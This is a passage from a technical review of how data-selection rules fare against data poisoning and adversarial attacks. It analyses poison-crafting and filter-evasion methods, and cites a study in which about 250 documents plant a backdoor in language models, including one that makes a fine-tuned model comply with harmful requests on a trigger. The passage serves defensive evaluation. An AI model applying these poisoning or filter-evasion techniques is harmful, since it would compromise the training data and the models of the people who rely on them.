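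EPIC's closest competitor was a form of adversarial training. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) create new poisons during training and add them to each batch, so that the network becomes less sensitive to them. In the 40-epoch test, one version had an attack success rate of 1 per cent and an accuracy of 90.7 per cent. EPIC with 20 per cent medoids was slightly worse on both measures, at 1.3 and 89.0 per cent, but took 19 minutes instead of about two hours. Training without any defence took 15 minutes.

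The same comparison shows that a short training run can make every defence look more effective than it is. Gradient matching succeeded against undefended networks 25 per cent of the time after 40 epochs and 45 per cent after 200.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much dropping images can slow the fall in training loss. This bound concerns the model's quality and doesn't guarantee that EPIC finds the poisons. They assume that the attacker knows the defence, but they didn't test attacks designed to evade it. They argue that poisons with similar gradients throughout training would take too much computation to make, and leave to future work whether a better choice of starting images could help the attacker.

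### Easy and hard targets

Each of these success rates is an average over targets, and some targets are far easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, once for each of the nine wrong classes, and trained eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 78.9 per cent, but 59 per cent of the 900 attacks worked every time and 17 per cent worked less than 40 per cent of the time.

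To predict a target's difficulty without attacking it, Xu and colleagues train networks on clean data and record how often they classify the target correctly during training:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘ,ₙ(t) = y}

EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. M is the number of training runs, N is the number of epochs in each, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. With 100 runs of 40 epochs, the score is an average over 4,000 predictions. A related score, DPS, is the share of the most frequent prediction, so it doesn't require the true label.

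Gradient matching succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time on the 50 plane images with the highest EPA and 93.8 per cent on the 50 with the lowest. Some of that gap may be spurious, because a clean network may already misclassify a low-EPA image in the way the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues mention excluding such cases from a later analysis but not from this one. These cases could account for at most 11 points of the gap, because a network can give an image only one of the nine wrong labels.

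The network's final confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. In one comparison, two groups of planes both had average confidence above 99.8 per cent, but attacks succeeded 47 per cent of the time against the group with the higher EPA and 91 per cent of the time against the other. EPA predicts attack success better at the extremes than in between. Among 200 randomly chosen targets, its correlation with the success rate was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and only −0.14 for gradient matching. It failed on TinyImageNet, where the lowest-EPA images were the hardest to poison in three of four comparisons. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images.

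EPA also ignores which wrong class the attacker wants. The poisoning distance covers this with a clean model's weights w:

δ = min{η > 0 : f(t; w − η∇L(t, truck)) = truck}

One measure is the smallest single gradient step that makes the network classify a given image of a frog as a truck. Another measure, τ, uses the altered weights from that step to calculate a lower bound on the share of poisons needed to produce those weights by training. For each true class in CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues reported both measures for the wrong classes with the highest and lowest attack success rates. Each measure ranked the two wrong classes correctly for eight of the ten true classes.

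They recommend reporting an attack's success on the targets that are hardest to poison, which are the worst case for the attacker. The worst case for a selection rule is the targets that are easiest to poison. In CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 70 per cent of the time on ten easy (low-EPA) targets with only 50 poisons, but reached only 73 per cent on ten hard (high-EPA) targets with 2,500. A filter that removed 450 of 500 poisons might protect most images but leave the easiest targets exposed. However, the 50 remaining poisons may be weaker than 50 that the attacker had optimised together.

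### A fraction or a count?

Papers on image poisoning usually give the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this makes results comparable by holding the share at 1 per cent while the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while feature collision's rose from 46 to 78 per cent and the clean-label backdoor's from 6 to 92 per cent. The same percentage can therefore produce a weak attack or a strong one. The convex polytope result also suggests that the number of poisons is not all that matters, since its success rate fell even as that number rose from 5 to 500.

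For language models, there is better evidence for stating the attacker's budget as a number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learnt to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's, so if the budget had been stated as a percentage, the largest model would have seemed over 20 times easier to poison.

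The pattern held for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they were packed densely into batches, perhaps because it has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

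If a pool contains P poisons and the selection ratio is r, random selection keeps about r × P of them, so their number falls but their share of the training set stays the same. Random selection therefore gives no protection if an attack's success depends on the share of poisons, but it can look like a defence if success depends on their number. At a ratio of 20 per cent, it would keep about 100 of 500 poisoned documents, which was too few for the attack to succeed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. An attacker could restore the original number by planting five times as many.

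To show that it finds poisons, a selection rule has to beat random selection at the same ratio on the same poisoned pool. Yang and colleagues' main comparison lacks this control. Their analysis of which images EPIC drops suggests that it finds effective poisons far more often than chance would, but they don't give an attack success rate for networks trained after removing the same number of images at random.

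## Can an attacker target the selection rule itself?

Gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope produce poisons that work once a network trains on them, but neither attack helps the poisons get through a selection step. An attacker who knows the selection rule can also design the poisons to pass it. Researchers have attacked filters and uncertainty-based selection this way, poisoning between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the data.

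### The attacker's problem

Let T be the clean candidate pool, P the attacker's examples and m the largest number he can add. He wants to solve

max over P of A(θ̂), subject to |P| ≤ m

where S = select(T ∪ P)

and θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σ L(F(x; θ), y), summed over the examples (x, y) in S

A measures what the attacker wants from the finished model, such as high error on clean test images or a high attack success rate. If he alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the altered versions replace the originals in T.

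The pixels affect A only through training, as with the poisons meant to lower clean accuracy, so this problem is much harder than the one FGSM and PGD solve. To judge a single candidate P, the attacker must run the selection rule and then train a model on the subset it selects. With 200 epochs of training on a 20 per cent subset of CIFAR-10, twenty PGD-style steps would take at least 40 million gradients, compared with one million for ordinary PGD-20 on the whole pool.

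The selection step is also hard to attack with gradients, because an image is either in the subset or out of it. A slight change to its pixels usually doesn't move it across the cut-off, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. The cut-off also moves, because each score can depend on the rest of the pool, including the other poisons. Attackers therefore target a smoother substitute, such as the score itself or a region of feature space that the rule is likely to accept.

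### Corrupting the choice of features

An early attack of this kind targeted the selection of input features. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) studied malware detectors that count how often each of 114 keywords appears in a PDF file. The detectors used LASSO, ridge regression or the elastic net, all of which fit a linear model while penalising large weights. An engineer can then keep only the keywords with the largest weights. LASSO's penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so it usually keeps few keywords.

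The attack moves one poisoned file at a time along the gradient of the detector's error and refits the model after each move. To find that gradient, Xiao and colleagues assumed that the fitted weights stay optimal as the file changes. They could then compute the effect of retraining by solving a system of linear equations, which is practical for a small linear model.

Each detector trained on 300 files. Adding 75 poisoned files, 20 per cent of the enlarged set, raised LASSO's error from 2 to 20 per cent. The choice of keywords collapsed much sooner. Xiao and colleagues compared the keywords chosen with and without poison using the index

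I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

where d is the number of keywords available, k is the number in each choice and r is the number the two choices share. Two random choices of 30 keywords from 114 share about eight on average, which gives an index near 0, while identical choices give 1. For LASSO the index fell almost to zero with less than 5 per cent poison, or fewer than 16 files.

The attacker did about as well with a separate sample of files as with the detector's own training set. Ridge regression was less affected by the attack, perhaps because it spreads its weights over more keywords and so depends less on any one file. These results apply to data selection only by analogy, since the methods choose features (columns) rather than training examples (rows). The training set was also very small, at 300 files.

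### Getting past a filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked filters that drop suspicious examples before training. Each filter removed 5 per cent of every class, so it acted as a data selection method that kept 95 per cent. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to at most 3 per cent of the clean data, so the filters removed more examples than the attacker added.

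The five filters used different signs of trouble:

- distance from the centre of the class;
- distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres;
- a high loss under a model trained on the unfiltered data;
- distance from a low-dimensional space that captures most of the variation in the data;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues tested each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error against all of them. None of the existing attacks they tried could evade the filters. Their own attacks raised the error of a linear classifier from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam dataset and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews.

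The method includes placing the poisons close together. Six nearly identical poisons each have five neighbours right beside them, so the nearest-neighbour filter does not flag them, even if the group is far from all the clean data. Clustering also makes the model behind the high-loss filter more likely to fit the poisons. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not weaken the attack in a simplified setting with two classes, a support vector machine or logistic regression, and a fixed convex region of acceptable points for each class. In that setting, copies of just two points, one per class, can produce any model weights that scattered poisons can. The attacker can evade a filter for exact duplicates by adding a little noise to each copy.

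This result matters for EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are isolated. Yang and colleagues argued that poisons with similar gradients would take too much computation to make. For linear classifiers, clustering reduces the computation, because the attacker only has to optimise two points. It is an open question whether this also holds for deep networks, which the theorem does not cover.

Clustering doesn't fool the filters based on class centres, because 3 per cent of the examples can't move a centre far. Against these, the attacker keeps his poisons inside the region the filter accepts. As in PGD, he takes a gradient step and then projects each poison back into the allowed set, which is now the filter's region instead of a range of pixel values. The gradient is

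∂L/∂x = −gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x)

Here g is the average gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the last factor describes how the poison's own training gradient changes with its features. The formula estimates how the retrained weights would respond to a small change in the poison, so the attacker retrains once per step instead of once for every feature he might adjust.

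This version was too slow for IMDB, which has 89,527 features, so Koh and colleagues also developed faster ones. In one, the attacker first chooses decoy weights, which have a high test error but fit the training data well, and then looks for poisons that would lead training to those weights. The attacker can require the poisons to have a low loss under the decoy weights, so a defender can't remove them by dropping high-loss examples.

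The damage depended heavily on the dataset. With 3 per cent poison, the gradient-based attack raised the error on images of dogs and fish from 1 to 8 per cent, but barely affected a classifier separating handwritten 1s from 7s. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters protect the digits against small amounts of poison. An evaluator who tested only on digits would have overrated the filters that failed on Enron. The damage also depended on the details of the attack. A basic version, without clustering and two other improvements, never raised the Enron error above 10 per cent.

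Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. But they underestimate the attacker by also assuming that the filter keeps all the clean examples, although they note that a clever attacker might trick it into discarding particularly useful ones. That risk is probably greater at a selection ratio of 20 per cent than at 95 per cent, because at 20 per cent the rule discards most of the clean pool anyway, and a small shift in its scores can change which examples it keeps.

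### Making poisons look informative

Active learning selects the kind of unusual examples that filters drop. An engineer starts with a trained model and a large pool of unlabelled data, and pays people to label only the examples that should improve the model most. Common rules choose the examples the model is least certain about. The entropy rule picks those whose predicted probabilities have the highest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is greatest when all classes are equally probable. The least confidence rule picks examples whose most probable class has the lowest probability, and the margin rule picks those with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes.

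Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, designed a backdoor attack on these rules. The attacker has the current model's weights and can alter images before they enter the pool, but can't change the labels that people later give them. The attack works as follows:

1. Rank the new images by entropy and go down the list until there are enough images of the target class, say trucks.
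2. Make 100 variants of each truck by adding noise, blurring it or changing its brightness and contrast.
3. Add the trigger to every variant, keep the one with the highest entropy, and use it without the trigger as the starting point for the next round.
4. After up to 15 rounds, put the most uncertain version in the pool.

This is a genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by mutation and selection. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients.

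In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker poisoned 0.5 per cent of the pool, using a pattern of faint stripes as the trigger. The engineer selected 1 per cent of the pool in each of ten rounds and retrained the model after each round. The table gives the final percentages with and without the 15 rounds of optimisation.

| Selection rule | Poisons selected, no optimisation | Poisons selected, optimised | Attack success, no optimisation | Attack success, optimised |
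|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| Margin | 14.6 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Entropy | 29.1 | 89.4 | 29.7 | 43.7 |
| Least confidence | 28.5 | 95.8 | 27.1 | 48.2 |

The entropy rule selected 89.4 per cent of the poisons, all in the first round. The poisons made up 0.5 per cent of the pool and the engineer selected only 1 per cent of it, so about 45 per cent of the first batch was poisoned. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

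Zhi and colleagues report success rates of up to 94 per cent, but exploiting the selection rule added only about 10 points to that figure. It comes from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with 1 per cent of the pool poisoned, where random selection already gave the attacker 84.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the gain was about 32 points with the least confidence rule and half the poisoning budget. The triggers were also strong. The stripes had an amplitude of 50, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, which is about six times the usual pixel limit of 8, although Zhi and colleagues describe them as imperceptible.

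The selection rate alone can exaggerate the threat, because a selected poison doesn't always work. With a different trigger, based on Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, the least confidence rule selected 88.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 poisons, but the attack succeeded only 26.5 per cent of the time. The success rate was 55.1 per cent when Zhi and colleagues forced the engineer to take every poison in the first round. On SVHN, the same trigger's success rate stayed at about 10 per cent under every rule, even when all the poisons were selected.

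The attack also depends on having the model that the selection rule uses. When the attacker optimised the poisons on a network with a different architecture, or just a different random initialisation, both the selection rate and the success rate dropped to about the level of random selection. Using several networks at once did not help. Zhi and colleagues explain that an image that makes one network uncertain often doesn't make another uncertain, even if the two perform similarly. They give no figures for this experiment, so it is weak evidence that an engineer could defend a rule just by retraining the proxy with a secret random seed.

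That defence isn't available to everyone. Acharya and colleagues suggest using a pretrained encoder such as CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, as the proxy for geometric median matching. Anyone can download CLIP's weights, so an attacker could optimise poisons on the exact proxy the victim uses.

### Influence scores

The gradient formula used against filters also points to a weakness in rules that rank examples by their estimated influence, such as the optimisation-based method in the attacked-pool tests. A simple rule of this type would score an example x by

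s(x) = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

where g is now the average gradient over a set of validation images and ∇ℓ(x) is the example's own training gradient. The score estimates how much the validation loss would rise if training gave x more weight, so the rule would keep examples with the lowest scores. If the weights are held fixed, the derivative of s(x) with respect to the features is exactly the gradient that Koh and colleagues follow upwards to do damage. An attacker with a similar proxy and similar validation images could follow it downwards until his poison looked helpful.

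A poison aimed at one frog image could look helpful without losing its effect, because one image has almost no influence on an average over thousands of validation images. A poison meant to lower accuracy in general would have to exploit errors in the estimate, because the rule measures what the attacker wants to damage. The attack is therefore possible in principle, but its success rate against a deep network would depend on how accurate the estimate is for that network and how closely the attacker's proxy matches the victim's.

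### What the geometric median protects against

Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to corruption by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad examples that can move it arbitrarily far. The average's breakdown point approaches zero as the pool grows, because a single unbounded example is enough, while the geometric median's is one half, the highest possible value.

The difference comes from how strongly each example pulls on the estimate. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so an example twice as far away pulls twice as hard. The geometric median minimises the sum of plain distances, so every example pulls with the same strength wherever it is. If the estimate moved very far from the clean data, the clean examples would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and as long as they were in the majority, their combined pull would be stronger than that of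 the other examples.

Geometric median matching can still select poisoned examples even when its target is robust. In the earlier example, one entry of 500 moves an average from 0 to 5. If the 99 clean entries are the whole numbers from −49 to 49, that entry moves the geometric median, which in one dimension is the ordinary median, only from 0 to 0.5.

The method of Acharya and colleagues then picks examples using a running total that starts at the target. At each step it takes the remaining example whose product with the total is largest, adds the target to the total and subtracts the example it took. The total starts at 0.5, so the first pick is 500. The total is now −499, so the method next takes a run of low numbers, which bring the total back up. Its first 20 picks are 500, every number from −49 to −34, and 47, 48 and 49. Their average is −1, close to the clean average of 0, as the theorem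 guarantees. But the subset contains the poison and a very lopsided sample of the clean numbers. A random subset of 20 would include the poison only one time in five.

The theorem does not restrict which examples are in the subset. The example is artificial, because real feature vectors rarely differ so much in length, and scaling them to the same length would remove the poison's advantage. But it shows that the greedy search can be a weak point even when the target is sound.

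Less extreme poisons reveal a different limit. Suppose the clean values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker replaces 20 per cent of them with a tight cluster to the right.

| Position of the cluster | Shift of the average | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The median moves by the same amount in every row because it depends only on how many values lie on each side of it. It is much more accurate than the ordinary average when the cluster is far away, but this advantage shrinks as the cluster gets closer, and at a distance of 1 the average is more accurate. A high breakdown point is therefore no reason to expect better results against an attacker who stays close to the clean data, as the attackers of Koh and colleagues did to get past the filters.

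For this reason, the PGD and FGSM tests provide little evidence about the guarantee, and good results under them can't confirm protection against arbitrary corruption. Neither attack coordinates the images to move a centre in feature space, and shifts towards different wrong classes may partly cancel out.

Acharya and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to the theorem. They drew 1,000 points in two dimensions, with up to 45 per cent from a second cluster centred nearly 12 units from the clean one, and had each method keep 10 per cent. As the corrupted share grew, random selection, herding and the moderate rule picked more corrupted points, while geometric median matching largely avoided them. But they fixed the second cluster's position in advance instead of adapting it to the selection rule. A selection-aware attacker would try moving the same points closer to the clean cluster, or spreading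 them out to exploit the greedy search.

An attacker might also exploit batching. To save time, the published algorithm can split the pool into batches and use a separate geometric median for each. If the batches follow the order in which the data arrived, an attacker who controls 10 per cent of the pool could fill one batch in ten entirely with poisoned examples. Shuffling the pool first would prevent this.

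### Why pixel attacks don't carry over to text

An attacker can't change a word slightly, as he can a pixel. Even when a model's input is only word counts, as in the Enron and IMDB tests, a gradient step may produce a count of 0.01. Koh and colleagues allow fractional counts during the attack and then round them at random, so that 0.01 becomes 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. This keeps the average count correct but can make a poison much easier to detect. Each Enron example has 5,116 word counts. If every count were 0.01, the squared length of the vector would be about 0.5. After rounding, about 51 counts would be 1 and the squared length would be about 51, so a distance filter that accepted the first vector might reject the second.

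Koh and colleagues therefore changed the attack to limit the expected distance after rounding, which raised the test error by a few more points. Xiao and colleagues suggest using the gradient only as a guide. The attacker finds the counts where the gradient is steepest, changes them one at a time by a permitted amount, and keeps the change that does the most damage.

Language models also depend on word order, which makes the problem harder. A model receives text as a sequence of tokens, each with an arbitrary ID number, so adding 1 to that number produces an unrelated token. The model converts each token into a vector, and the attacker can calculate a gradient for that vector. But a sign step usually ends at a point that matches no token. The nearest token may be the original, which leaves the text unchanged, or one that alters the meaning of the sentence. ε also has no natural equivalent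 for text, since deleting the word "not" can reverse a statement.

An attacker can instead propose replacement words, score each version with the proxy and keep the best. The genetic algorithm of Zhi and colleagues works this way on images, and it could be adapted to text by swapping words rather than blurring images. With 100 variants per round and 15 rounds per document, optimising 250 poisoned documents would take 375,000 forward passes through the proxy, which is little computation compared with pretraining a language model.

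The attacker would also need text that passes for normal. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents straight into the training data, and a filter that scores fluency might well have rejected the gibberish in them. Such a filter would probably have more trouble catching fluent poisons, such as text that switches language after a trigger.

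## Does the choice of attack change the ranking when the trained model is attacked at test time?

A test-time attack does not change the candidate pool, so the selection rule affects the results only through the decision boundary that the final network learns. In the published comparisons, the ranking of methods by robust accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation budget. FGSM often gives a different ranking from stronger attacks, while PGD and AutoAttack give mostly the same ranking.

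### Keeping the easy images

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, propose a rule called EasyCore, which keeps the images that a network finds easiest. Its score is the average input gradient norm:

AIGN(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓLᵢ(x, y)‖₂

Here N is the number of training epochs and Lᵢ is the proxy's loss at epoch i. The gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, as in FGSM and PGD. A typical image of a truck soon has a small gradient, whereas an odd-looking or mislabelled one keeps a large gradient for much longer. EasyCore trains one proxy on the full pool and keeps the images with the lowest scores, so it favours typical images, unlike forgetting, GraNd and EL2N, which favour atypical ones.

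The argument for the rule is that fitting hard images bends a network's decision boundary around them, which can bring the boundary closer to easy images. Ramesh and colleagues illustrate this with 1,200 points in two dimensions. A network trained on the easiest 720 had a visibly smoother boundary than one trained on all of them.

The main test used PGD-20 with a budget of 8/2550 to attack ResNet-18 networks trained in the ordinary way on each subset. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

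| Method | CIFAR-10, 5% kept | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyCore | 46.66 | 51.71 | 52.12 | 56.11 | 34.43 | 31.88 |
| Random | 44.63 | 54.53 | 49.82 | 49.51 | 29.33 | 24.45 |
| Moderate-DS | 45.16 | 54.37 | 49.75 | 51.52 | 25.77 | 24.22 |
| Craig | 44.49 | 52.90 | 46.28 | 48.51 | 31.27 | 24.80 |
| Greedy k-center | 36.58 | 49.74 | 44.34 | 47.52 | 27.86 | 23.77 |

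EasyCore ranked first in every comparison except on CIFAR-10 at a selection ratio of 20 per cent, where it ranked fourth of five. It trailed random selection by 2.8 points at that ratio and led Moderate-DS by 4.6 points at 60 per cent. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, these gaps are about 2.6 and 4.4 standard errors, so neither looks like noise.

EasyCore came fourth mostly because of its lower clean accuracy, which was 77.4 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for random selection. Its network resisted the attack slightly better. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 67 per cent correctly under attack, compared with about 64 per cent for random selection. At a ratio of 60 per cent, EasyCore's clean accuracy was only 3.7 points lower, and its resistance to the attack more than made up for the gap.

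For the other four methods, robust accuracy fell on both datasets as the ratio rose from 20 to 60 per cent, even though clean accuracy rose. Every network trained for 300 epochs, so those trained on the 60 per cent subsets also had three times as many weight updates as those trained on the 20 per cent subsets. The results can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

### A budget below one grey level

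A budget of 8/2550 is a tenth of the usual 8/255, or 0.8 of a brightness step in a standard 8-bit image file. Two different 8-bit images must differ by at least one full step somewhere, so the attacker would have to feed fractional brightness values straight into the network. On ImageNet, Ramesh and colleagues used an even smaller budget, 0.4 of a step.

They call this a weaker attack and don't explain why they chose it, but the likely reason is that ordinarily trained networks score close to zero at the usual budget. Even 0.8 of a step reduced the accuracy of the network trained on a random 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 from 93.3 to 49.5 per cent. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about 1.7 steps. At the usual 8 steps, all five methods would probably score too close to zero to be ranked.

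A small budget can therefore reveal differences that a larger one hides. It shows which subset leaves the boundary slightly farther from the test images, but not which network would do best at 8/255. Suppose one network's boundary is between 1 and 2 steps from 60 per cent of the test images, a second network's is more than 8 steps from 50 per cent, and both almost touch the remaining images. The first network is more accurate under attack with a budget of 0.8 steps, at 60 per cent against 50, but the second is more accurate with a budget of 8 steps, at 50 per cent against 0.

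A second reason for caution is that Ramesh and colleagues report results only for PGD. Networks that train on easy images for a long time may become so confident that their gradients vanish and PGD fails. Testing with AutoAttack would have helped rule this out.

The EasyCore experiments also covered adversarially trained networks, with the full budget of 8/255. Training used TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for predictions that change under attack. With 20 per cent of CIFAR-10, EasyCore reached 38.7 per cent accuracy under attack and random selection 36.3, although EasyCore had trailed in the ordinary setting. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 68.1 per cent against 66.9. With a training budget of 8/255, EasyCore led random selection at all four ratios on both CIFAR datasets, by up to 5.9 points. On ImageNet-100, with a budget of 4/255, random selection led by 52.8 to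 51.7 per cent at a ratio of 40 per cent, though each ImageNet-100 figure comes from a single run.

We cannot attribute the reversal on CIFAR-10 to the stronger attack, because the training method also changed. The comparison also leaves out Moderate-DS and k-center.

### Selecting images for adversarial training

Most earlier work on test-time robustness used selection to make adversarial training faster. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, extended a method from their paper *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021). It works as follows:

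1. Train adversarially on the whole pool for a warm-up period.
2. Attack every image in the pool using the current network.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each attacked image, using only the last layer to save time.
4. Choose a weighted subset whose combined gradient is close to that of the whole pool, using Craig or a similar rule called GradMatch.
5. Train adversarially on that subset for a fixed number of epochs (often 20), then return to step 2.

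Danskin's theorem justifies attacking the images before computing the gradient. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within the budget around each image. Under the theorem, the gradient of that highest loss is the ordinary gradient at the point where it occurs, which an attack such as PGD finds approximately. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for most neural networks, so the justification is heuristic.

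Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove a bound on the training loss. Suppose the loss is convex with slope at most σ, and the weights always stay within a distance Δ of the best weights θ*. Then after T steps, with a suitable step size,

min over t of L(θₜ) − L(θ*) ≤ Δσ/√T + (Δ/T) Σₜ Γₜ

where Γₜ is the distance between the gradient of the whole pool and that of the weighted subset at step t. Longer training shrinks the first term, but the second term shrinks only if the subset matches the pool more closely. This is why the method selects by gradient. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the bound motivates the method without guaranteeing its results.

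The next table gives some results for the GradMatch version. The evaluators ran PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. On CIFAR-10, they limited the change to each pixel to 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they limited the total length of the perturbation instead.

| Network, training and dataset | Share kept | Minutes, whole pool | Minutes, subset | Robust accuracy, whole pool | Robust accuracy, subset |
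|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 344 | 179 | 44.19 | 41.52 |
| ResNet-18, PGD, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 293 | 148 | 41.39 | 45.23 |
| ResNet-18, PGD, SVHN | 30% | 389 | 126 | 53.02 | 50.41 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2,713 | 1,364 | 45.49 | 42.16 |

Selection made training two to three times faster, usually with a loss of two or three points. The rise in robust accuracy in the second row does not by itself show that the discarded images were harmful, because another experiment suggests that the length of training also matters. When Dolatabadi and colleagues halved the number of epochs for the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with the whole pool rose from 45.5 to 48.9 per cent, and training took 1,024 minutes. Shorter training on the whole pool was therefore faster and gave higher robust accuracy than full-length training on a selected half. Selection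 still helped with half the epochs, since training on a selected half took about 520 minutes and reached 49.0 per cent.

Ramesh and colleagues compared EasyCore with the Craig version of this method, without its warm-up on the whole pool. With 20 per cent of CIFAR-10, the Craig version, which chose a new subset every 20 epochs, reached 40.3 per cent robust accuracy and EasyCore reached 38.7. At 60 per cent, EasyCore led by 48.0 to 46.0. On CIFAR-100 at 20 per cent, EasyCore led by 19.9 to 12.7, but random selection also beat Craig there, with 14.1, so Craig without its warm-up was a weak baseline.

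Training with Craig's repeated selection took about twice as long as training with EasyCore at a ratio of 5 per cent, and 1.08 times as long at 60 per cent. Both figures are consistent with the number of passes over the pool. Training on a 5 per cent subset for 100 epochs is equivalent to five passes, and attacking the whole pool for each new selection adds roughly five more. At 60 per cent, training is equivalent to sixty passes, and the attacks still add roughly five. These times exclude EasyCore's proxy and the adversarial training used to choose Craig's first subset.

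### PGD, AutoAttack and the budget

The work of Li and colleagues allows a more direct comparison of attacks, because they tested the same networks with AutoAttack and with PGD at three budgets. They compared six ways of training a ResNet-18:

- adversarial training on the whole pool;
- Bullet-Train, which uses the whole pool but varies the amount of attack computation between images;
- Adv-GRAD-MATCH, which selects by gradient in much the same way as Dolatabadi and colleagues;
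- Adv-GLISTER, which selects a subset that should give a low loss on attacked validation images;
- each of the two selection rules combined with Bullet-Train.

The combined methods trained fastest. On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, Adv-GLISTER with Bullet-Train cut training time from 416 to 73 seconds per epoch, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 49.1 to 40.8 per cent.

The table below gives Kendall's tau for pairs of rankings of these six methods, calculated from the published accuracies. The selection rules kept 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 or 50 per cent of CIFAR-100. MART is another loss for adversarial training that combines accuracy with resistance to attack. Li and colleagues don't state AutoAttack's budget, but accuracies under AutoAttack are slightly below those under PGD at 8/255, which suggests the budget was the same.

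| Rankings compared | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | TRADES, CIFAR-100 | MART, CIFAR-10 | MART, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 and AutoAttack | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| PGD at 4/255 and 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| PGD at 8/255 and 16/255 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| PGD at 4/255 and 16/255 | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.20 |

Changing the budget reordered the methods far more than replacing PGD with AutoAttack did. The rankings at 4/255 and 16/255 are almost unrelated. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, for example, Bullet-Train was best at 4/255, with 70.2 per cent, about seven points ahead of Adv-GLISTER. At 16/255 it scored 16.1 per cent and fell behind both plain selection rules, although they used less than a third of the data in each epoch. This is evidence that a ranking at a small budget may not hold at a larger one, which is the weakness of EasyCore's main test. EasyCore's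 two budgets differ even more, by a factor of ten.

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack can change which method ranks higher. With MART on CIFAR-100, Adv-GRAD-MATCH had 26.1 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 25.1 per cent for training on the whole pool. Under AutoAttack, the order reversed, with 21.2 per cent for Adv-GRAD-MATCH and 22.7 per cent for the whole pool. An evaluator who ran only PGD would have concluded that discarding half the data made the network more robust.

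The rankings are uncertain because the tables have no error bars and many of the gaps are below half a point. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, Adv-GLISTER led Adv-GRAD-MATCH by 0.1 points under PGD at 8/255 but trailed it by 0.6 under AutoAttack. This reversal could easily be chance. The comparison also omits random selection, although Li and colleagues report that random selection had beaten an earlier loss-based rule.

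### Attacks that move pixels or change colours

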